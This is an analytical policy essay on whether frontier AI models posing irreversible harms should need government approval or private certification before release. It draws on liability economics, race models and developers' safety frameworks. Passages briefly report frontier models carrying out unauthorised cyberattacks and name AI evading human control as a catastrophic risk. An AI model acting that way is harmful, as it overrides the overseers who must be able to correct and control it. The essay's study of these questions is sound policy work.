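# Government Approval or Private Certification for Irreversible AI Harms

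## What is being asked, and of which harms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They can write software, carry out research tasks and act on other computers with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, and in the United States the developer usually decides when a model is safe enough to release. During 2025 and 2026, many legislators, think tanks and company heads came to believe that somebody outside the developer should check the most dangerous models. They still disagree about who should do the checking and whether that checker should be able to block a release. The disagreement matters most for irreversible harms, meaning damage that later action cannot undo and money cannot compensate for, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

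The case for government approval begins with the fact that liability, insurance and customer anger take effect only after something has gone wrong. Compensation requires surviving victims and a company that can pay, and no company could pay for a pandemic. A developer can therefore lose at most its own value, while everyone else could lose far more, and an examiner paid by the developer has reasons to be lenient. On this view, someone accountable to the public must examine a model before release and be able to refuse it. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, writes that the United States already vets medicines, nuclear technology and cars before they reach the public. Cars fit the argument less well, since American carmakers certify their own compliance with safety standards and the regulator mostly intervenes later, through recalls.

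Supporters of private certification can accept all of this about the harms and still doubt that the government is the right gatekeeper. The federal office that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, which even Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, considers too small for systematic work. New models appear every few months, while an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. That delay can itself do harm if the model held back would have found a drug or closed a security hole. An official with the power to hold back a model for safety could also use that power out of spite, a worry that grew after the government suspended access to an Anthropic model in June 2026. Private examiners could pay market salaries and rewrite their tests as the models change. Developers would have a reason to hire strict examiners,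 because insurers would have to pay for a disaster and customers would not want to be involved in one.

### From a promise to a licence

The weakest arrangement is the developer's own promise. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision, which the company could also reverse on its own. Developers make more general promises in voluntary safety frameworks, which state which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It also created a channel for reporting serious incidents and a civil penalty for noncompliance,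 according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). Developers still write the frameworks and choose when to release their models.

Under opt-in certification, a developer asks an outside body to check it against a published standard and receives a certificate if it passes. Anthropic obtained such a certificate in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's procedures and gives little information about how dangerous any one model is. A competitor without it can sell as freely as before.

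Under a mandatory audit, developers cannot choose whether to be examined. Tam notes in *United States*, his survey of the new state laws, that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations. Because the audits are annual, a new model can be on the market for months before an auditor examines it.

Under a veto, a model may be released and kept running unless an authority or court forbids it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, is a bill of this type. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down its system, and defying an emergency order would cost the company up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

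Approval reverses the default, so a model stays in the laboratory until an authorised body permits its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would work this way (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would go further, requiring federal approval for high-risk systems and a charter, renewable every ten years, for the company itself (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*).

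Veto and approval have the same result when an official refuses a model, but they differ when nobody acts, perhaps because the agency is short of staff or its tests are unclear and no one wants to sign. Under approval, the release is delayed, and the developer and its would-be customers bear the consequences, whereas under a veto the model is released and the public bears the risk. The burden of proof also differs. An approval system requires the developer to persuade the authority, while a veto leaves the authority to find the danger itself and act quickly enough for the order to matter.

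Some bills are hard to classify as government approval, and the answer depends partly on what happens when the government misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. So the bill resembles approval for up to 60 days, after which a developer could release a model the agency hadn't finished reviewing, just as if the agency had been satisfied with it.

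Sexton objected that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, similarly complained that the bill let developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models. The bill does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but that is a veto, and the critics wanted a decision on every dangerous model.

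Who does the examining is a separate question from what effect the finding has. MONITOR would require approval but, like FRONTIER, relies on private independent verification organisations for the evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, as Hashim and colleagues describe it. Both private and government examiners can therefore work under rules that allow a release to be blocked. Much of the dispute over "government or private" is easier to understand once each side has said what effect it wants the finding to have.

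### Where the law draws the line

Each of the stricter proposals covers only some of the harms AI can cause. They don't cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. The strictest duties are based on a catastrophic-risk category, which is a kind of severe harm that a law or proposal lists by name.

SB 53 defines the harms it covers by size and cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The July federal bill, in the text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same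 casualty and damage figures.

The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such an event, so the law can apply before anyone dies, but someone has to judge the odds beforehand. The words "single incident" exclude a million small frauds, even if they add up to far more than $1 billion. The threshold of fifty casualties, about the scale of a bad industrial accident, is low compared with the harms that drive the debate. The definition therefore includes disasters that societies have recovered from as well as ones they might not.

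Anthropic (2026) recommends a definition in line with SB 53 in its Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 proposal to governments. It gives no figures of its own, only the phrase "significant death, injury, or damage". It names four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, the loss of human control over an AI system, and automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. SB 53 has no counterpart to automated research, which Anthropic counts only in key domains where it could speed up or enlarge the other three risks. Anthropic expects the whole list to change as models do.

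A second threshold determines which developers are covered. Anthropic would include a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. FRONTIER sets its basic threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, with further tiers by spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Both rules cover only a few large firms and would miss a small laboratory that reached a dangerous capability cheaply. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

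### In what sense irreversible

Anthropic describes its four risks as "difficult to reverse", which is rightly a weaker claim than "irreversible". The legal thresholds measure how large a harm is, not whether it lasts. Under SB 53, forty deaths, which nothing can reverse, fall below the threshold for a catastrophe, while a billion dollars of ruined equipment meets it even though an insurer could cover the loss.

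Biological weapons are the clearest case of irreversible harm. Deaths cannot be reversed, and a contagious pathogen keeps spreading even if its makers want it to stop. The instructions for making it cannot be recalled either, so withdrawing a model does not undo the help it has already given someone with the hard steps.

Most damage from cyberattacks can be repaired. Engineers restore systems from backups and fix the vulnerability. The serious exceptions are patients who die while a hospital's systems are down and secrets that can't be made secret again. How much a society can repair also depends on how it prepared, so governments can make some harms more reversible by spending money beforehand. The second half of Anthropic's framework lists public investments meant to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from.

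Loss of control varies in severity. In a mild case, an AI agent strays beyond its instructions and its operators switch it off. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, raising fears that AI could one day evade human control altogether. That outcome would be fully irreversible, because people would no longer have the power to correct it. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, falls somewhere in between, because the developer cannot get the copy back but the thief may never misuse it.

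Automated research, in which one AI system designs a better one, differs from the other three because it hurts nobody by itself. It is on the list because it could shorten the time people have to notice and correct a fault, and so make a recoverable mistake elsewhere permanent.

### Who wants what

Several of the people who shaped this debate run, or helped to found, companies that the rules would govern.

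- Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, favours private examiners with a government licence, which developers would join by choice in return for a safe harbour, meaning protection from some lawsuits.
- Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice; Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.
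- Dario Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, having warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, as the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) recounts.
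- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator: industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and its reviews would start out voluntary and might later become a condition of selling.
- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency and proposes an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies, with access to models and markets as the lever.
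- Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a binding decision before every frontier release and would accept either CAISI or licensed private examiners to supply it.
- The Center for Data Innovation has argued for enforcing existing law and setting standards for how AI performs, in preference to regulating the technology as such; its parent organisation takes money from large technology companies.

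The comparisons with familiar agencies can mislead. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States, which is approval, whereas a power to block a model is only a veto. Anthropic's framework is less definite than its chief executive's slogan. In it, Anthropic offers governments a range of ways to stop a model and says they could begin with a lighter one. OpenAI's position has also shifted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. In its federal blueprint of June 2026, the company asks for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these depend on testing methods that do not yet exist.

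Critics also suspect the large companies of wanting rules that only large companies can meet. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. That is a reason to read the executives' proposals closely, but it doesn't show which level of oversight is right, since the same companies would also do well without regulation. Others want a ban instead of any form of approval or certification. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", regardless of who has examined it.

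### Federal law in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no federal statute requires approval, certification or an audit before a frontier model is released. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, though the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government nevertheless stepped in twice over the summer to restrict or delay particular models. Three bills before Congress or in draft, MONITOR, SAFE and a revised FRONTIER, would let it block dangerous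 models. Only SAFE has a sponsor from each party. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, though Hashim and colleagues say the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers both the scope and the timing of any new law uncertain.

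## How irreversibility changes the case for checking before release

Liability can help prevent even irreversible harm, provided that damages are large enough and likely enough. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, whether or not the money could restore the victims. Supporters of government approval often say that lawsuits come too late because they follow the harm, but this overlooks that incentive. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell argues that much of the justification for liability has to lie in the incentive, since ordinary insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than courts do.

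In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, an accident then has probability p(x), and the accident would cause harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total of precautions and expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h and it chooses that level of care. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, which leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly. Both results fail if the company can't pay h, or if nobody successfully sues it.

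### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, working paper; journal version 1984) compares liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. Shavell thought the choice depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These tests also apply well to AI, though he was not writing about it.

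Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is sensible if the company understands the danger better than an official does. An AI developer knows how it trained its model and can run whatever experiments it likes, but it can know more than the government and still not know enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) says that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work or how to control them. Some of the knowledge is also common to every developer. *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* (Dewees 1992), which applies Shavell's tests to pollution, notes that the facts needed to control a pollutant are often much the same from one site to the next. One agency can gather them once, whereas litigants would have to present them to courts repeatedly. Similarly, a good test of whether a model can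 guide someone through making a pathogen would work on any company's model.

Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a strong reason for regulation. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $20 trillion of damage, its owners can lose only a twentieth of the total. A $1 precaution that prevents $10 of expected harm therefore saves them only 50 cents, so they have no financial reason to take it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It leads companies to take too little care and to undertake too many risky activities.

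For smaller harms, the law can require anyone entering a dangerous business to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) studied both kinds of rule, which American law applies in fields such as driving and hazardous waste. The law can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. These measures would do little for a harm as large as a pandemic. Allowing only companies that could pay for the damage from a pandemic to train frontier models would amount to a ban.

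Insurance would work well if an insurer could cover the whole loss and see how careful the developer was. The premium would equal the expected harm, p(x)h, so the developer would save money by being safer. Shavell explains that insurers who can't observe care typically sell only partial cover, so that the customer still has something to lose. A catastrophe could also exceed the insurer's assets, and a pandemic would bring claims on many other policies in the same months. Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The developer, meanwhile, has little reason to buy cover beyond its own value, because it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. Insurers can still make developers take care to prevent ordinary accidents, where they can pay for the losses.

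Dewees found that pollution victims often don't sue, because each suffers only a little, the illness appears years later, or the evidence is only statistical. Courts have traditionally asked whether the defendant more likely than not caused the plaintiff's harm. If a chemical raised the lung cancer rate by a third, it would account for only one case in four, and no single patient could win. Victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would have suffered enough to make suing worthwhile, but proving the cause would be hard. They would need to find the attacker, show which model the attacker used, and show that its help mattered when textbooks and rival models were also available. If the developer had published the model's weights, it might have no record of the attacker's conversation with the model. If people had permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no working court to hear the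 case.

When injurers often escape liability, the usual correction is to raise damages. If victims win only one time in five, a court should award five times the harm, so that the company's expected payment equals the harm. That doesn't help here, because a company that can't pay for the full harm can't pay five times that amount.

Another weakness of negligence is that courts generally consider how carefully a company carried out an activity, but not whether it should have done so much of it. Shavell mentions research and development as difficult to include in the standard of care. A developer could therefore follow the best known practice for each release and owe nothing, even if that practice was inadequate and it would have been better not to build the model.

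Administrative cost is the most evenly balanced of the tests. Liability costs nothing to run until somebody is hurt, whereas an approval office has to examine many harmless models, so *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers lawsuits the better tool for very improbable events. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin, and Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Frontier AI also has few developers, which Ball thinks makes it relatively easy for the law to track. But he adds that companies change their models almost weekly, so an office that had to approve every update would soon be overwhelmed. The cost of approval therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a new model.

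Of these considerations, ability to pay should matter most in a catastrophe. A developer's superior knowledge does the public little good if the developer has no financial reason to act on it. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But his companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators make mistakes when they know too little and liability works poorly when injurers escape it or can't pay.

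All this supports some kind of rule in advance, but it does not by itself justify requiring approval. A government could require good security and careful testing, fine companies that neglected them, and still let everyone release models without asking permission. The case for holding a model back until somebody has examined it depends on timing.

### What waiting is worth

A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam can still build next year if it waits, but it can't recover the valley if it builds now. If it expects to learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, it should consider waiting to decide, which may be better than either building now or ruling out the dam for good. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. The extra value of keeping the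 choice open is a kind of option value. Even a government that isn't risk-averse and cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

Waiting has option value only if useful information arrives before the decision. A thirty-day delay postpones release without improving the decision if nobody tests the model during that time, or if the tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

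In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) applied similar reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals that it is, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one.

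In this model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is μ × λ × η × the size of the loss, where μ is the current belief that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology would cause the disaster, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason to wait, because if η is zero, the expected loss is zero and society should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. Even someone quite worried about a technology would have no reason to delay it if any damage would end when people stopped using it.

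In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, an average of 20 years before any harm appears, a 50% chance that a sector cannot stop using it, and damage of one to five times output in an affected sector. Twenty years without visible harm would lower the estimated chance that the technology is harmful from 20% to about 8%. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to cases in which the damage is large.

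Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, if the uses that harm the public most harm the companies least. A separate tax on each use could correct this, but the government would need very detailed information to set it. A cruder rule would allow low-risk uses and ban the riskiest ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind always improves on leaving companies alone.

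The forty and sixty years should not be taken as forecasts. The 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, and the paper acknowledges "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter. It also assumes that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. The comparison between delaying a gain and risking an irreversible loss still applies to frontier models. A test before release can provide in a few weeks some of the information that the people in the model spend decades waiting for.

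### An invented example

Suppose a safe model is worth 100 to society, or 90 if testing delays it. A dangerous model causes a net loss of 1,000, and a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones, and a blocked model is worth zero.

Releasing at once gives an average of 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78. Testing first gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 90 − 0.02 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 79.8. Testing loses 14.2 in delayed or blocked benefits but prevents 16 in expected harm, so it is slightly better. The two choices would be equal if the chance of danger were about 1.8%.

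Now suppose the developer can recall a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 100. Testing still gives up 14.2 but prevents only 1.6, so immediate release is much better. The chance of danger would have to exceed 15% for testing to be worthwhile. The model's benefits and the quality of the test are the same as before, and only the size of the loss has changed. This is why it makes sense to require a check for biological weapons before release but to fix ordinary software faults afterwards.

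A company that can pay at most 50 weighs the original, irreversible case differently from society, even if it receives all the benefits and victims always win in court.

| Who is deciding, and the largest loss they count | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Society, if the loss of 1,000 is irreversible | 78 | 79.8 |
| Society, if recall limits the loss to 100 | 96 | 83.4 |
| A company that can pay only 50 | 97 | 83.6 |

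An irreversible catastrophe matters even less to the company than a recallable fault matters to society. The company would choose testing voluntarily only if it were able to pay about 890. Otherwise, it would need a benefit worth at least 13.4 to take the test, which could come from safe harbours, insurers or cautious customers.

Taking the test is not enough, either. Of 1,000 models, the test would block 65, of which 16 would be dangerous and 49 safe. A developer whose model failed would know that the model was about 25% likely to be dangerous. On average, releasing it would still gain the company 55, while society would lose 178. Because the company has no financial reason to act on a failed voluntary test, the result must be binding, or the company must face a penalty as effective as a ban.

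A tax could be such a penalty. If a developer had to pay 20 to release an untested model, about 4 for one that had passed testing and nearly 250 for one that had failed, its interests would match society's. It could afford the first two charges, though it could never pay for the catastrophe, because a tax on expected harm is much smaller than the harm itself. But the tax would work much like approval, since somebody would have to test the model to set the charge, and the charge for a failed model would exceed anything the developer could earn from it.

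### What delay costs

Testing comes out only narrowly ahead in the example, which ought to worry its supporters. Immediate release would be slightly better if the test caught 70% of dangerous models instead of 80%, or if the delay reduced a safe model's value to 88 instead of 90. A slow or inaccurate check can do more harm than no check, even when the danger is real and irreversible.

Patients can die while a useful model is held back, and drug regulators have always faced this trade-off. In the example, three out of four blocked models are safe, although nobody can tell which. Lost benefits can be as irreversible as the harms the test is meant to prevent, so the calculation should include irreversible losses from blocking models as well as from releasing them.

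The two errors still differ, because a developer can repair a blocked model or return with better evidence, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen that is already spreading. If a right to retest meant that the 5% of safe models that fail the test eventually reached the public, and each was worth 80, the value of testing first would rise from 79.8 to 83.7. Retesting would not help the patients who died in the meantime, and the difference between the errors shrinks if officials treat every refusal as final.

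The objection that nobody knows the probabilities is harder to answer. In the example, someone who puts the danger at 1% should release and someone who puts it at 3% should test, and no available evidence could settle which of them is right about a real model. Larger harms reduce this disagreement. If the loss were 10,000, both should test, because testing would be better at any chance of danger above roughly 0.2%. But with a loss above about 21,000, even a model that had passed the test would not be worth releasing, so anyone who can imagine a bad enough outcome can justify blocking every release. To avoid that, a checking system needs evidence that a particular model makes a particular disaster more likely. A catastrophic-risk category helps only by limiting the inquiry to a few harms.

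Another objection is that people learn about a technology mostly by using it. If so, delaying a model's release also delays finding out whether it is safe, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning. This is a good argument for releasing a model and watching it closely when the possible harms are reversible, but when they are irreversible, the first evidence of danger may be a catastrophe. Releasing to a few trusted users is a sensible compromise, but it is possible only while the developer controls access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as Ball notes, malicious users can remove its safeguards.

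Liability can also hold back useful work, so choosing it over approval doesn't avoid this problem. Research by Galasso and Luo, cited in Gans (2024), found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Companies that fear unpredictable court rulings may delay products even if no official tells them to.

### Who should run the check

The examiner in these calculations could be a government agency or a private organisation acting under a licence. Someone other than the developer must be able to refuse a release, because the developer counts only 50 of a loss of 1,000. The result in the example depends on how many dangerous models the examiner catches, how many safe ones it blocks and how long it takes.

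An agency might catch 90% of dangerous models but work so slowly that a safe model is worth only 80 by the time it is released. If it wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, as before, its check yields 72.5, which is worse than no check. A private examiner with the same rate of wrong refusals might catch only 75% of dangerous models but work fast enough that a safe one is still worth 95 at release, which would yield 83.4. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the agency does better, yielding 54.5 against the private examiner's 38.4, because the harm from the additional dangerous models the examiner misses outweighs the value it saves by working faster. If competition for clients led the private examiner to catch only half of the dangerous models, its check would yield 78.4 at a loss of 1,000, barely better than releasing everything untested.

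Neither a private certifier nor government officials would pay for a catastrophe caused by a model they approved. The certifier probably has fewer assets than the developer, so threatening it with lawsuits runs into the judgment-proof problem again, since it couldn't pay damages larger than its assets. The public is more likely to blame officials for allowing a disaster than for blocking a safe model that would have led to a new medicine.

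## How competition weakens voluntary safety frameworks

If a company takes the time to test a dangerous model thoroughly, its rivals may release theirs first. The company may then lose customers and investors, and the public may face the danger anyway. Developers who would all prefer a careful industry may therefore each decide not to be careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model of a race to work out when this happens.

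### When a race rewards recklessness

In the simplest version, two developers compete to build a system that will dominate its field. A safe developer takes precautions at every step and needs W rounds to finish. A reckless developer skips them and works s times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. A reckless developer also has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

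Precautions cost money as well as time, and both developers earn something from their products along the way, but these sums hardly matter if the prize is large and close. What matters then is each developer's average winnings per round:

- If both are safe, each averages B/2W.
- If both are reckless, each averages (1 − r)sB/2W, because they finish sooner but may lose everything.
- If only one is reckless, it averages (1 − r)sB/W and the safe one gets almost nothing.

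The developers are better off both being safe when B/2W is greater than (1 − r)sB/2W. The prize and the length of the race cancel out, leaving r > 1 − 1/s.

But each developer makes that choice separately. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Safety is then more likely than recklessness to take over only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and reckless rivals. That requires B/2W to be greater than (1 − r)sB/W + (1 − r)sB/2W, which simplifies to r > 1 − 1/(3s).

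If r lies between these two values, everyone in the race would gain from safety, but competition makes developers reckless. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. When s is 1.5, meaning a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, the zone runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33%, developers are better off racing, because finishing sooner is worth the risk to them. Above 78%, developers are careful because the danger to themselves is high enough.

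Suppose the risk is 60%, and choose units in which B/W is 100.

| | Against a safe rival | Against a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 50 | 0 |
| A reckless developer earns | 60 | 30 |

Whatever its rival does, each developer earns more by being reckless, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

At a risk of 70%, a reckless developer would earn 45 against a safe rival and 22.5 against a reckless one. A developer that was certain its rival was safe would now choose safety too, earning 50 instead of 45. If it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or reckless, it would still choose recklessness, which would earn about 34 on average instead of 25. Safety becomes the better response to a safe rival when the risk r exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%. Above that level, developers might need only reliable information about one another, which a trustworthy private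 certificate could provide. Below it, a developer gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is safe, so the payoffs have to change. A heavy fine, customers who refuse to buy, or an authority that refuses the release could change them.

The problem remains even if precautions cause only a little delay. The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), so it is widest when the speed advantage is smallest. If skipping precautions made a developer only 4% faster, the zone would run from 4% to 68%. Developers would lose very little by all slowing down, but the one that finished slightly earlier would still win the whole prize.

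More competitors make the zone larger, because any one reckless developer can win the race. When the prize is distant, steady earnings matter more than finishing first and safe developers usually prevail, and Han and colleagues even found cases in which more risk-taking would increase welfare. They warn regulators against imposing precautions without knowing what kind of race they face.

### What the race leaves out

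The boundaries of 33% and 78% are so high because a reckless developer in the model loses only its own winnings in a disaster. They are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Han and colleagues found that sharing the damage among the racers doesn't change the result when the prize is close, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. If each disaster also did outsiders damage worth ten times the prize, safety would be better for society at any risk above about 1.6%, instead of 33%. The developers would have no new reason to be careful, so at any risk between about 1.6% and 78%, competition would produce recklessness even though safety was better for society. Competition therefore adds to the problem that a company can't pay for a catastrophe.

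In other respects, the model's race is harsher than the real market. Several frontier developers have customers at once, and one that releases a few weeks late doesn't lose all its business. In the example with a 60% risk, competition would stop favouring recklessness once the slower developer kept more than a quarter of the prize. The model also gives the safe developer nothing when its reckless rival has a disaster. If the safe developer took the prize instead, the top of the zone would fall from 78% to about 54%, although a large enough catastrophe might leave no prize.

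Real developers also disagree about the risk and can choose how careful to be, whereas the companies in the model can only be safe, be reckless or copy their rivals. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race, and that general-purpose AI may require several races on different timescales. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives some evidence of the burden of caution, reporting that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If a developer without this monitoring worked 20% faster, the dilemma zone would run from 17% to 72%, but computing power is only one limit on a developer's speed.

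Exposure does little to discourage recklessness when the prize is close, because a developer who is caught loses that round's earnings but can still win the race. In one simulation by Han and colleagues, the chance of exposure was 50% in every round, and reckless developers still took over when the risk was 60%. This is a reason to doubt that publicity or small fines would be enough. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) later added private regulators who can slow a reckless company down.

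Nobody can measure r for a real developer, and s is hardly easier to measure. But the companies have published several versions of their safety frameworks, and the changes between versions show how much they expect competitors to affect their precautions.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted a rule in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most severe risks. It would score each model's risk after adding safeguards, release only models that scored "medium" or below, and stop developing any that scored above "high". OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule in February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

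Two months later, in April 2025, OpenAI replaced it. Under the new version, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it can be released. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Under the new version, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

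OpenAI's reason was that a competitor's release could raise overall risk so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The argument is reasonable for a single company. If anyone can already get help with a pathogen from an unprotected model, a second company's refusals won't stop many attackers. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy as rivals' models become more dangerous. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could set the level of safeguards for the industry, with the others staying just above it. A second unprotected model would also matter a good deal if somebody managed to withdraw the first.

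Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have already released. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gives that baseline risk.

Critics objected to the clause at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the broader criticism that the new version was clearer than the old one but didn't commit OpenAI to much, because it left open how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, the change came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. One would expect a race to shorten reviews, though automating tests could also shorten them.

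The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw the situation in the race model and reserved the right to respond by being less careful. It doesn't prove that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard, because OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's original promise was stronger. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer quotes a passage requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024 but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

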